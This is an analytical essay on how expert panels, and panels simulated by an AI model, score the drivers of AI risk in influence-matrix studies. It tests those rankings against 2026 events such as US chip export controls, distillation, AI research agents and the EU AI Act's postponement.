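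In the education study, about 13 of the 18 factors concern teaching or learning directly, so a factor picked at random would have a 72% chance of being one of them. Khodabakhshian and colleagues conclude that the future of education depends on human interaction as well as technology. This may well be true, but the list contained no budgets, laws or computing facilities that could have ranked above human interaction. They also recommend targeted budgets, high-speed internet and an independent body to protect privacy. These may also be good ideas, but the map can't support them because the experts never scored them.

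Mohebbi and Torfi's result is the hardest to predict. The two drivers of AI development in Iran were singularity challenges and the organisations that monitor new technology or support start-ups, whereas most people would expect government policy or infrastructure to be the drivers in such a country. This is the kind of surprise that Godet's school hoped for. Yet in their abstract, Mohebbi and Torfi give the expected answer, that Iran's AI development depends heavily on government support and suitable infrastructure. That emphasis isn't unreasonable, since both factors are relays on the map, but Mohebbi and Torfi do not use their most surprising finding to challenge the conventional advice.

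A research team could run this test routinely by asking a few outsiders to write down their predictions before the panel starts scoring. If the final ranking matches those predictions, the team could still publish it, but should present it as a record of common opinion.

### Compute, rivalry and alignment

Compute, competitive pressure and alignment progress are not among the top drivers in any of the five studies, but most of the studies did not score them. The results therefore do not show that these factors have little influence on AI risk.

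Mohebbi and Torfi come closest, with an infrastructure factor that includes computing and recommendations that include looking into a national supercomputer. But the factor also covers data and communications networks, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of extra chips. They also scored competition and bargaining between countries, which resembles competitive pressure among states, but that factor was not among their final six. None of their factors measured alignment progress.

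The education list and the six ethical obstacles include none of the three. In the ISM study, "controllable AI with clear accountability" is loosely related to alignment but mainly concerns who takes responsibility when a system fails. Shokri and colleagues cite a work on computing power but do not name compute among the main drivers.

These omissions are mostly reasonable for the studies' purposes. A school doesn't need to know whether AI companies are racing one another before it decides how to train teachers. The problem arises when someone uses a ranking from a study of adoption or ethics to set priorities for advanced AI. Transparency might be the most influential of six ethical obstacles and still affect the chance of a catastrophe less than compute does.

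Even studies of similar subjects can't easily confirm one another. Shokri and colleagues and Shoul and colleagues both rank transparency highly, but both lists draw on the literature on AI ethics and governance, where transparency is a standard item. Transparency could not have come first in Mohebbi and Torfi's study because their screening removed data transparency before the scoring. *Causal Mapping of Ethical Components in Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Human Resource Management* lists employee training and organisational trust among its ethical components. Shoul and colleagues' list includes neither, so neither could rank first in their study.

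### Different wording or a different world?

Maps should differ somewhat because countries and industries work differently, and a method that gave the same ranking everywhere would be suspicious. But differences between countries and industries are hard to tell apart from the effects of how each study frames its question, chooses its list of factors and defines them.

Four of the five teams in the table work in Iran, but their top drivers range from classroom collaboration to singularity challenges, so national setting alone can't explain the variety. The teams asked about different subjects and gave their experts different lists of factors.

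The effects of framing and setting can get mixed up, as with "human resources", which is the top driver in the ISM study but a dependent factor in Mohebbi and Torfi's. The results differ partly because the term means leadership and team diversity within an organisation in the first study, and developing and keeping specialists in a whole country in the second. The settings also differ. A company can appoint an ethics leader on its own, while Iran's ability to keep AI researchers depends on pay, investment and international relations. Mohebbi and Torfi's most pessimistic scenario includes a wave of emigration by skilled people.

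The same problem affects any comparison with the six-factor example, where talent is a driver. Mohebbi and Torfi's list includes government support, large investments and geopolitics, all of which could affect talent, while the six-factor list includes only one cause of talent, competitive pressure. Talent may also depend more on other conditions in Iran than in a country that attracts researchers from abroad, but the longer list would probably raise its dependence in any country.

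Two panels in different countries could separate these explanations by each scoring both lists with the same definitions, but none of the five studies did this. If the panels classed talent differently on the same list, the cause would be a difference either between the countries or in the panels' judgement. If one panel classed talent differently on the two lists, the cause would be framing.

An easier check is to compare individual cells of the matrix instead of classes. Suppose a country imports all its chips and is unusually exposed to export rules, so its panel scores regulation's effect on compute as 3 instead of 2. Compute then has scores of (5, 5) against a mean of 4.67 and becomes a relay. It also became a relay when the original panel split regulation and halved the scores, but that panel didn't believe regulation had a stronger effect on compute. A government comparing the two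 maps could see this difference in the matrices, but not in the charts alone.

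## How the panel shapes the scores

Two panels can also disagree about the same list of factors. In *Navigating ethical minefields*, Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025) gave the same questionnaire on 14 risks of generative AI to 15 developers, 15 end users and 15 policymakers. The end users were professionals in fields such as healthcare, finance and education, and the policymakers included government advisers, regulators and lawyers.

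Each person worked alone in a spreadsheet and rated every ordered pair of risks on a six-point scale, from "no influence" to "very high influence". With 14 risks, each person made 14 × 13 = 182 judgements.

Jonnala and colleagues analysed the answers with grey DEMATEL, which first turns each verbal rating into a range because people may mean different things by a word like "high". It then reduces the ranges to single numbers and adds up direct and indirect influence as ordinary DEMATEL does. The final tables contain no ranges, so readers can't see from them how uncertain any score was.

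### Three groups, three rankings

Jonnala and colleagues report that toxic output and improper usage ranked high in all three groups. Each risk's total influence is the sum of its row in their published tables. The table shows this total for eight of the 14 risks, with ranks in brackets.

| Risk | Developers | End users | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts (inputs meant to trick a model) | 3.03 (1) | 2.33 (3) | 2.52 (1) |
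| Toxic output | 2.12 (7) | 2.76 (1) | 2.47 (2) |
| Improper usage | 2.28 (3) | 2.52 (2) | 2.39 (4) |
| Poor explanation of outputs | 2.35 (2) | 2.22 (4) | 2.40 (3) |
| Output bias | 2.14 (6) | 2.07 (6) | 2.31 (5) |
| Data bias | 1.90 (11) | 1.57 (8) | 1.72 (8) |
| Confidential data in prompts | 2.15 (5) | 1.10 (12) | 1.22 (10) |
| Hardware vulnerabilities | 1.96 (10) | 0.34 (14) | 0.37 (14) |

The claim holds for improper usage, but only partly for toxic output. The paper describes toxic output as the developers' most influential risk, although it ranks seventh in their table, barely above their average of 2.09. The paper also says that toxic output has an especially strong effect on hallucinations, but the developers' figure for that effect, 0.07, is the lowest in the row.

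Jonnala and colleagues calculated a distance between each pair of groups for every risk. Developers were roughly 0.3 to 0.8 from each of the other groups, while end users and policymakers were less than 0.1 apart. The rankings show the same pattern. The rank correlation is 0.96 between end users and policymakers, but only 0.60 between developers and end users and 0.68 between developers and policymakers.

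Some of the developers' distance may come from how they used the scale. DEMATEL normally divides each group's scores by that group's largest total, so a group that rates most links about equally ends up with higher totals across all factors. The developers' scores vary much less than the other groups'. Developers could see connections among most of the factors, or they may have got tired and kept giving similar answers.

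According to the paper, adversarial prompts, data bias and output bias divided the groups most, while hardware vulnerabilities and confidential data in prompts drew broad consensus. But in the influence totals, hardware has the largest gap between developers and each of the other groups, and confidential data has the second largest. Averaging the three groups would put hardware last of the 14 risks, and a regulator who saw only the average would not know that developers disagree with the other groups.

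Each profession had only one panel, so a difference between developers and policymakers could have arisen by chance, as it could between any two groups of 15 people. However, the other two groups' scores matched closely, which suggests that chance alone doesn't change the scores much.

### Why would toxic output be a cause?

On total influence, the groups mostly scored the effects of toxic output as stronger than its causes, even though the study's glossary describes toxic output as a result of some kinds of input or of biased training data.

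| Link | Developers | End users | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output → adversarial prompts | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial prompts → toxic output | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Toxic output → data bias | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Data bias → toxic output | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Toxic output → software security issues | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Software security issues → toxic output | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

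Some of these scores could be reasonable. Attackers learn from harmful outputs which prompts work. Toxic text that people post online can also end up in the training data of later models, as Jonnala and colleagues mention. But it is hard to see how an offensive answer could create a flaw in the software used to build a model, yet end users scored that effect six times as high as the reverse.

Some respondents may have read the table backwards, taking the factor in each row as the one being influenced. If all the end users had done so, the corrected ranking would put adversarial prompts first, software security second and toxic output fifth. The published tables don't show whether this happened, but a few control questions with an obvious direction of influence would have.

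People may also have rated how much a risk worried them. Toxic output is easy to picture, and someone who thinks it matters a lot may give it high scores all along its row without considering each link. In that case, end users and policymakers would agree because they had heard about the same risks. They would also agree if both groups were right, so their agreement can't show which explanation is correct.

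More people would not help much to tell these apart. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, then *n* panellists are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, a panel of 15 is worth 2.9 independent people and a panel of 45 is worth 3.2. All 45 people in this study had the same definitions, similar briefings and probably much of the same news.

### Where the errors come from

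The organiser first chooses whom to invite. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, relay the criticism that senior decision-makers often dominate expert groups, which narrows the range of views. They instead recruited renewable energy experts through the social network X, and used screening questions to check that each had five years in the field, a published article or a conference talk. This reaches people the organiser would not have thought of, but the volunteers still select themselves.

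The setting can also influence what people report. In *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, workshop participants named many risks to society, users and organisations but fewer in the AI system itself, such as poor accuracy or security. The paper suggests that their backgrounds or the workshop's connection with AI ethics may have led them to take the user's side. Equally honest participants in a workshop at a chip company might have shown the opposite imbalance.

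Experts tire more as the list gets longer. The environmental research institute SEI scored how 34 targets for sustainable development affect one another in Sweden, which takes 34 × 33 = 1,122 judgements. It calls the task tedious and says there is no short cut. Thompson and colleagues tried to find one by taking the strengths of links from published statistical studies and keeping the highest value where studies disagreed. This saves experts' time but exaggerates the links that researchers have studied most often, because the highest of five estimates is usually larger than the highest of two.

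Anchoring occurs when an early number or example pulls later answers towards it. Jonnala and colleagues explained the scoring with a worked example, in which toxic outputs amplify improper usage. Those two risks then came first and second among end users. They might have done so anyway, but there is no way to tell because every participant saw the same example. Giving half of them a different example would have measured the effect with almost no extra work.

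These participants worked alone, which protected them from pressure to agree. That pressure is a bigger problem in a seminar. Ross and Ross note that majority opinion or a dominant individual can determine a score in a conventional panel, and that the record rarely includes the dissent. In the six-factor example, one member could change compute's class by persuading the group to drop the single point for compute's direct effect on alignment progress.

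*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a better procedure for estimating how much AI helps attackers. Each expert first works individually, giving a best guess and a confidence interval under a four-step protocol designed to reduce overconfidence. Influence-matrix studies could easily do the same, although asking for an interval as well as a score would lengthen an already long questionnaire.

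### Do the same scores come back?

If a panel's scores measure something real, a similar panel should produce similar scores. There is little research on this, and the most direct comparison is from healthcare. In *Causal Relationship Analysis of the Patient Safety Culture*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2018) asked 11 experts in Taiwan how six aspects of hospital safety culture affect one another, then compared the results with an earlier DEMATEL study of the same six aspects, also with Taiwanese experts.

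Both panels rated teamwork climate the most important aspect and stress recognition (staff awareness of how stress affects their work) the least important. They agreed much less on which aspects were causes and which were effects. Between the panels, job satisfaction and working conditions changed from causes to effects, and stress recognition changed from an effect to a cause. Three of the six labels matched, as many as coin tosses would match on average.

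The aspects that changed labels were far from the dividing line between cause and effect. In the later study, stress recognition was the strongest net cause, at +1.20, and job satisfaction the strongest net effect, at −1.24. Teamwork climate kept its label, although its net score was only +0.11. A hospital that relied on the earlier study would have invested in job satisfaction as a cause, but the later study found that the other aspects drive it.

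Lee and colleagues note that hospital culture may have changed between the studies, so some of the reversals could be real. They also say that DEMATEL has no established check on whether an expert's answers are consistent. They kept every expert's answers because an unusual opinion might be unreliable or uniquely well informed.

The checks that researchers do use can be weak. *Identification of critical quality factors and critical satisfaction gaps*, a study of training for nurses, requires a "confidence" of more than 95%, which means that the average scores with and without the last respondent must differ by less than 5% on average. A large enough panel will nearly always pass, because one more respondent barely changes the averages. Suppose that 20 experts give a link an average of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a 21st gives it a 4. The average rises to 2.095, a change of 4.5%, so the panel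 passes even if the 21st expert disagrees this strongly about every link.

*DEMATEL-based gamified instructional design for music teacher education* uses a more informative measure, Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among experts' rankings to 1 for complete agreement. It can reveal a divided panel, but not a mistake the experts share or whether they would give the same answers a month later.

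### Shaking the matrix

An analyst who can't convene a second panel can still change the scores at random and see which rankings stay the same. Suppose each of the 16 scores in the six-factor matrix independently has a one in four chance of being a grade too high and a one in four chance of being a grade too low, and that a 3 may become a 4.

Capability ranks first on direct influence in the original matrix, but it ranks first alone in only 37% of the altered matrices. It ties for first in another 26% and loses first place in the remaining 37%. Alignment progress ranks last alone in 76%. Capability stayed first under every recoding of the grades that kept their order, so a ranking that withstands one kind of error can still be sensitive to another.

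Averaging helps if the panellists' errors are independent. With 15 people who each make errors of this size, capability's average score would be above compute's about 99% of the time. But if all of them overrate capability because a new model was in the news that week, the average will be too high however many people take part.

Published tests have found more stability than this. *A systems model of SDG target influence on the 2030 Agenda* ranks the United Nations' development targets by their influence on the others. Three alternative sets of weights all left the same three targets at the top, though in one set the second and third swapped places. Changing the weights greatly affected the sizes of the effects but hardly changed the order, which is evidence in favour of rankings. However, the test changed the weights of whole categories of links at once, which is less demanding than allowing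 for separate errors in each link.

Another approach is to reweight the experts. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019), on autonomous vehicles, reran grey DEMATEL with more or less weight on particular experts, because their experience differed, and checked the ranks and strongest links each time. This can show whether the result depends on one person, but it reuses the same answers, so it can't show how inviting other people would have changed the result.

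The test should also cover the indirect scores. *Stability of cross impact matrices* found that the order and classes of factors can change significantly once the analysis includes indirect paths, so even if the direct ranking is stable under random changes, the indirect ranking may not be.

### A panel inside one model

Ross and Ross used one AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate all five experts on Germany's energy transition, avoiding the cost of a human panel. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed them to be critical, to argue and not to agree too quickly. The experts then had to settle on one answer for every item and explain it.

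The answers went into a cross-impact balance analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that fit together. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) dates the method to 2001. A scenario assigns each factor one of its possible states. For each possible state of a factor, the analyst adds up the panel's scores for how strongly the other factors' assigned states promote or hinder it. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

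An invented example shows the check for one factor, compute.

| Influence on compute | Compute is scarce | Compute is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation is strict | +2 | −2 |
| Competitive pressure is high | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

A future with strict rules, high competitive pressure and scarce compute is inconsistent, because plentiful compute has the higher total. If the panel had scored the effect of competitive pressure as 2 instead of 3, both totals would be 0 and either state would be consistent. A single score can therefore determine whether a government prepares for a particular future.

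The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each. That requires 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 3 × 3), each with a confidence level, which few human panels would have the patience to provide. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations of the years from 2025 to 2050. They varied the scores by confidence level and added random shocks to the matrix, with a scale of 0.3 points. They measured a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it stayed consistent.

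This is a more thorough stress test than most influence maps receive. But the simulated experts also agreed on the size of the shocks, so the same model supplied both the scores and the estimate of how wrong they might be. If it was overconfident about the energy transition, it probably also made the shocks too small.

The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score. For example, the panel judged that there was stronger evidence for governments tightening policy after poor results on emissions than for relaxing it after good ones. A human expert could challenge that assumption, which is rarely possible with a score from a closed seminar. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the score.

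Ross and Ross caution that a consistent scenario may still not make sense as a story, and that causal language in the storyline doesn't establish causation. More of their simulated pathways reach net-zero emissions over time, which they attribute to the experts' scores. This result would be a forecast only if the model's assumptions about Germany were right.

### What cheap panels can measure

A simulated panel is cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so an analyst could try experiments that would be impractical with busy people. Half the runs could use toxic output as the worked example and half could use hardware. The analyst could randomize the question order to test whether later answers vary less, or split the regulation factor in two or reword its definition, then rescore the whole matrix. Each comparison would show how much the procedure alone changes the ranking, at least for that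 model.

These runs can't establish that a score is right. If the errors of simulated experts have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula a thousand of them are worth about two independent experts. The errors of five characters played by one model may well be more correlated than that, because the characters share the same training and differ only in their instructions. A narrow spread of answers would then show that the model is consistent, but a reader could easily mistake that consistency for certainty.

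Experts on AI risk are divided about using simulated experts. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants worried that the method was too new and had too little evidence behind it. There was also strong interest in testing it, because few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that simulated experts' risk estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers.

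A high correlation is encouraging but may not be enough to support a ranking. In the three-panel study, developers and end users had a rank correlation of 0.60 and disagreed about first place. End users and policymakers also disagreed about first place, despite a correlation of 0.96. A model could also agree with human experts because it learned their shared mistakes from their writing. Jackson and colleagues mention AutoElicit, a method in which language models supply starting estimates for statistical models. It was validated on tasks such as clinical classification, but AI risk factors are likely to be much more ambiguous.

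Ross and Ross suggest using a different AI model for each expert. That should reduce the overlap, since Gemini and ChatGPT mapped the Kissinger essay differently. But the models are trained on much of the same text, and none has a company to protect or voters to answer to. A human panel helps show how people with different interests see the system, and a model playing an industry representative can only approximate such a person's view.

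The sensible approach is to test a questionnaire on a simulated panel to find its weak points before people fill it in, and then compare the two panels' answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* already runs a human panel and a simulated one side by side. Cells where the panels disagree are good candidates for discussion, but those where they agree still need outside evidence.

### A test protocol

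A government that plans to act on an influence map could ask for the following tests before it sees the ranking.

1. Recruit a pool of experts from several professions and divide each profession at random among at least three panels. Differences between panels then show the effect of chance, and differences between professions can be compared with it.
2. Have everyone score alone before any discussion. Vary the order of the questions and the worked example, and include a few links with an obvious direction. Ask separately how important each factor is, to see whether people are giving the same answer twice.
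3. Some weeks later, have the same people rescore a random sample of cells without seeing their earlier answers or the ranking.
4. Change the scores at random thousands of times, using the size of the differences found in the rescoring and between the panels. This replaces a guess about the error with a measurement.
5. Repeat the scoring with at least one other defensible list of factors, in which a broad factor is split or two overlapping ones are merged.
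6. Publish each factor's range of ranks and how often it falls into each class, together with the cells on which the panels disagreed.

The people who analyse the scores should also work independently. The German science news service idw reports on a *Nature* study in which researchers separately analysed the same question and reached substantially different results, all by defensible methods. A team that chooses between MICMAC and DEMATEL after seeing both rankings is likewise free to choose its result, so it should commit to a method in advance.

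In the six-factor example, even the mildest version of the fourth test, moving one score in the matrix by one grade, changes the conclusion. The table shows the direct-influence ranks each factor could then have. Tied factors share the higher rank.

| Factor | Original rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Compute | 2 (tied) | 1–4 |
| Talent | 2 (tied) | 1–4 |
| Competitive pressure | 2 (tied) | 1–4 |
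| Regulation | 5 | 2–5 |
| Alignment progress | 6 | 6 |

A minister could still learn from this that the panel sees capability as highly influential and alignment progress as mostly a result of other factors. The table is no basis for choosing compute over talent as a place to intervene.

The protocol is practical for a list of this length. Thirty questions at a minute each take half an hour, so three panels of 12 people would need 18 hours of expert time for a full round of scoring. With 70 factors, the same round would take about 2,900 hours. Careful testing is therefore more practical with short lists, in which every factor is broad and the panel's definitions matter even more.

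## What happened when compute, talent, regulation and alignment changed

A panel could pass every test in that protocol and still be wrong about the AI industry, because the tests mostly compare experts with one another or with their own earlier answers. In 2025 and 2026 the United States changed its chip controls, the European Union postponed part of its AI law, AI agents took over some research work, and OpenAI shelved a model after its own tests. Each change affected a factor in the six-factor example, so we can use these events as an outside check on whether the other factors moved as the arrows imply.

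One event can't establish a score, because several things usually change at once. Anyone looking back can also pick events that support a link they already favour. It therefore helps to separate the recorded events from the explanation of how they are connected.

### Chip controls and Moonshot's schedule

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as happening in "fits and starts". Chinese companies found two ways around the controls, one of which was smuggling. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia chips. This supports Kilian's account of a black market, but not any particular estimate of its size.

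The other way was to rent American chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. Sites that work together count as a single data centre, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work among them. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

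A map with a strong arrow from compute to capability implies that Chinese models should now improve more slowly. The most specific evidence is in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

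This loss is a forecast and may not happen. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so any effect on models would hardly show by early December. Moonshot's rival Z.AI has already missed its November date for a model called GLM-5.5, but for another reason. One source partly blames American companies' safeguards against copying, and also said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

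Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed links this to export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and the crackdown on copying. If the gap does open, it will be hard to tell how much of it to attribute to the influence of compute.

Moonshot's forecast, at least, has dates anyone can check. Its Kimi K3 model was already causing argument in the United States in late July 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The next major model would arrive around January 2027 at the usual pace, and no earlier than July 2027 at the slower pace. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases on time, the arrow is weaker than the company thought.

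The rule's threshold also creates a natural experiment, in which a policy treats similar cases differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Chinese customers of a data centre just below the threshold keep their access, while customers of one just above it may lose theirs. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of chip access from the effect of the copying crackdown, which applies to both. But the developers near the threshold may be much smaller than Moonshot, and data centre operators have a reason to stay just below it.

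### How much do better algorithms replace chips?

Anthropic's account of its own models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computation, has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

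If algorithms do most of the work, it is odd that losing chips should double Moonshot's release interval. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide figures for checking whether the two claims conflict. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks, then related capability, *C*, to the number of operations used in training, *F*:

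$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

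The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. On these figures, better algorithms accounted for just over half of this growth and larger training runs for the rest. If a developer's algorithms kept improving at that rate but its compute stayed flat, it would need about 11 months to make the gain that the leaders make in six. That is close to what Moonshot expects, so both claims can be true.

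The close match may be luck. Ho and colleagues' estimates vary by model family. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability ranges from no change to fiftyfold, and the gain from algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Given these ranges, the 11 months could be anything from 7 months to nearly three years. Moonshot also fears losing chips it already uses, which would reduce its compute rather than hold it constant, and companies don't time releases by capability alone.

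The same figures give a rough idea of how far behind a developer would stay if it had a fixed share of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms. The range comes from the highest and lowest values of *k*.

| Share of the leader's compute | Lag, average *k* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 months | 1.8–3.0 months |
| A fifth | 5.9 months | 4.2–7.0 months |
| A tenth | 8.4 months | 6.0–10.0 months |

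On this estimate, a roughly tenfold shortage of chips would cause a nine-month lag. A government that wants a lead of several years would need more than chip controls.

The table assumes that an algorithm helps as much in a small training run as in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this may be wrong. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this. If many techniques work that way, a developer short of chips also gets less from new techniques, and the lags above are too small. An influence matrix scores every link separately, so it has no cell for two factors that strengthen each other's effects.

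A shortage of chips may also push developers towards better algorithms. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The chip controls may deserve some credit for this, but developers with plenty of chips improve their algorithms too. To show that the shortage caused the improvement, one would need evidence that efficiency rose faster in companies that lost access to chips than in those that kept it.

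### Distillation: an arrow on the empty diagonal

American companies want to stop others from copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from computing power that someone else has already used. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found disagreement about its importance. One unnamed American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have closed part of the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

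Distillation links the capability of the leaders to the capability of their followers. A map with a single capability factor would have to put this link on the diagonal, which stays empty by convention, so its readers would miss that each advance at the frontier makes catching up cheaper. They would also miss that the leaders can weaken the link themselves, without a new law.

Z.AI missed its date, but the explanation comes from one anonymous source. That explanation can be tested because American companies introduce safeguards at different times and with varying success. If distillation matters as much as the official said, Chinese developers that relied on a particular American model should slow down after its owner tightens access, while those that relied on other models should not.

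### Research labour that runs on chips

Panels that want to measure talent usually use data on hiring and migration. Hiring figures are hard to interpret because companies recruit most when they are already growing, so a rise in staff and a rise in capability can share a cause. A visa lottery would give better evidence because companies whose applicants win should otherwise be like those whose applicants lose, so any later difference in their research would show what the extra people contributed. But both sources count only people, and people did a shrinking share of the work in 2026.

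OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much its research staff use AI agents that write code and run experiments. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

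A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results suggest an arrow from capability to talent, or research labour, that the six-factor example lacks. They also suggest one from compute, because the agents run on chips. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the November report gives $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. If the arrow from capability scored 3 and the one from compute scored 2, talent would change from the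 example's clearest driver to a dependent factor. An export rule on chips would then also limit how much research a country can do.

The panel defined "talent" as people, so the term would first need a new definition. Agents and people also aren't interchangeable. In October the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If so, the people who can do that work will matter more, and a panel would be wrong to lower talent's influence score because of agents.

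The figures have other limitations. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify which tasks succeeded, and left out cases where the result was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so a rising success rate could partly reflect better choices. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the agents as producing more than three days of research "output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, which reflects effort rather than output.

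### Did the agents speed up AI progress?

It is well documented that agents do more of the work. Whether this has made AI itself improve faster is a separate question, and the map needs a loop from capability through research labour back to capability only if it has.

Progress has sped up on one measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

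Agents can hardly have started the faster trend, though they may have kept it going. OpenAI says its median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026, and the models released in February were in development before that.

Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on internal data. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has METR's overall judgement but little evidence to check it against.

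nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that now covers the METR assessment, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If agents had added a second boost on top of reasoning, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training later.

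This is a good argument about Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Neither late reasoning training nor agents explains all the data, and larger training runs or ordinary new ideas remain possible explanations.

Comparing trends before and after a date is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same break with their own method, but the method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that contained none. They also checked how a simple forecast made in September 2024 would have done over the following year. It would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just then,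 and factor lists from that summer are unlikely to have included them.

Better evidence would come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators regular access. A company could learn even more by giving a new agent to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and comparing their results.

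### Competition loosens some rules and tightens others

The signed version of the six-factor map gives competitive pressure a negative effect on regulation, because governments fear falling behind. The EU's delay of parts of its AI Act seems to fit. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to begin. The amendment moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

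Attributing the postponement to competition is an interpretation. When the European Commission proposed the change, it mentioned both competitiveness and technical standards that weren't ready. Late standards could have caused a delay even without competition. The same amendment also made the law stricter by banning, from December 2026, apps that create fake nude images of people. One test is whether lawmakers also postponed duties whose standards were finished. If they did, late standards can't be the whole reason for the delay.

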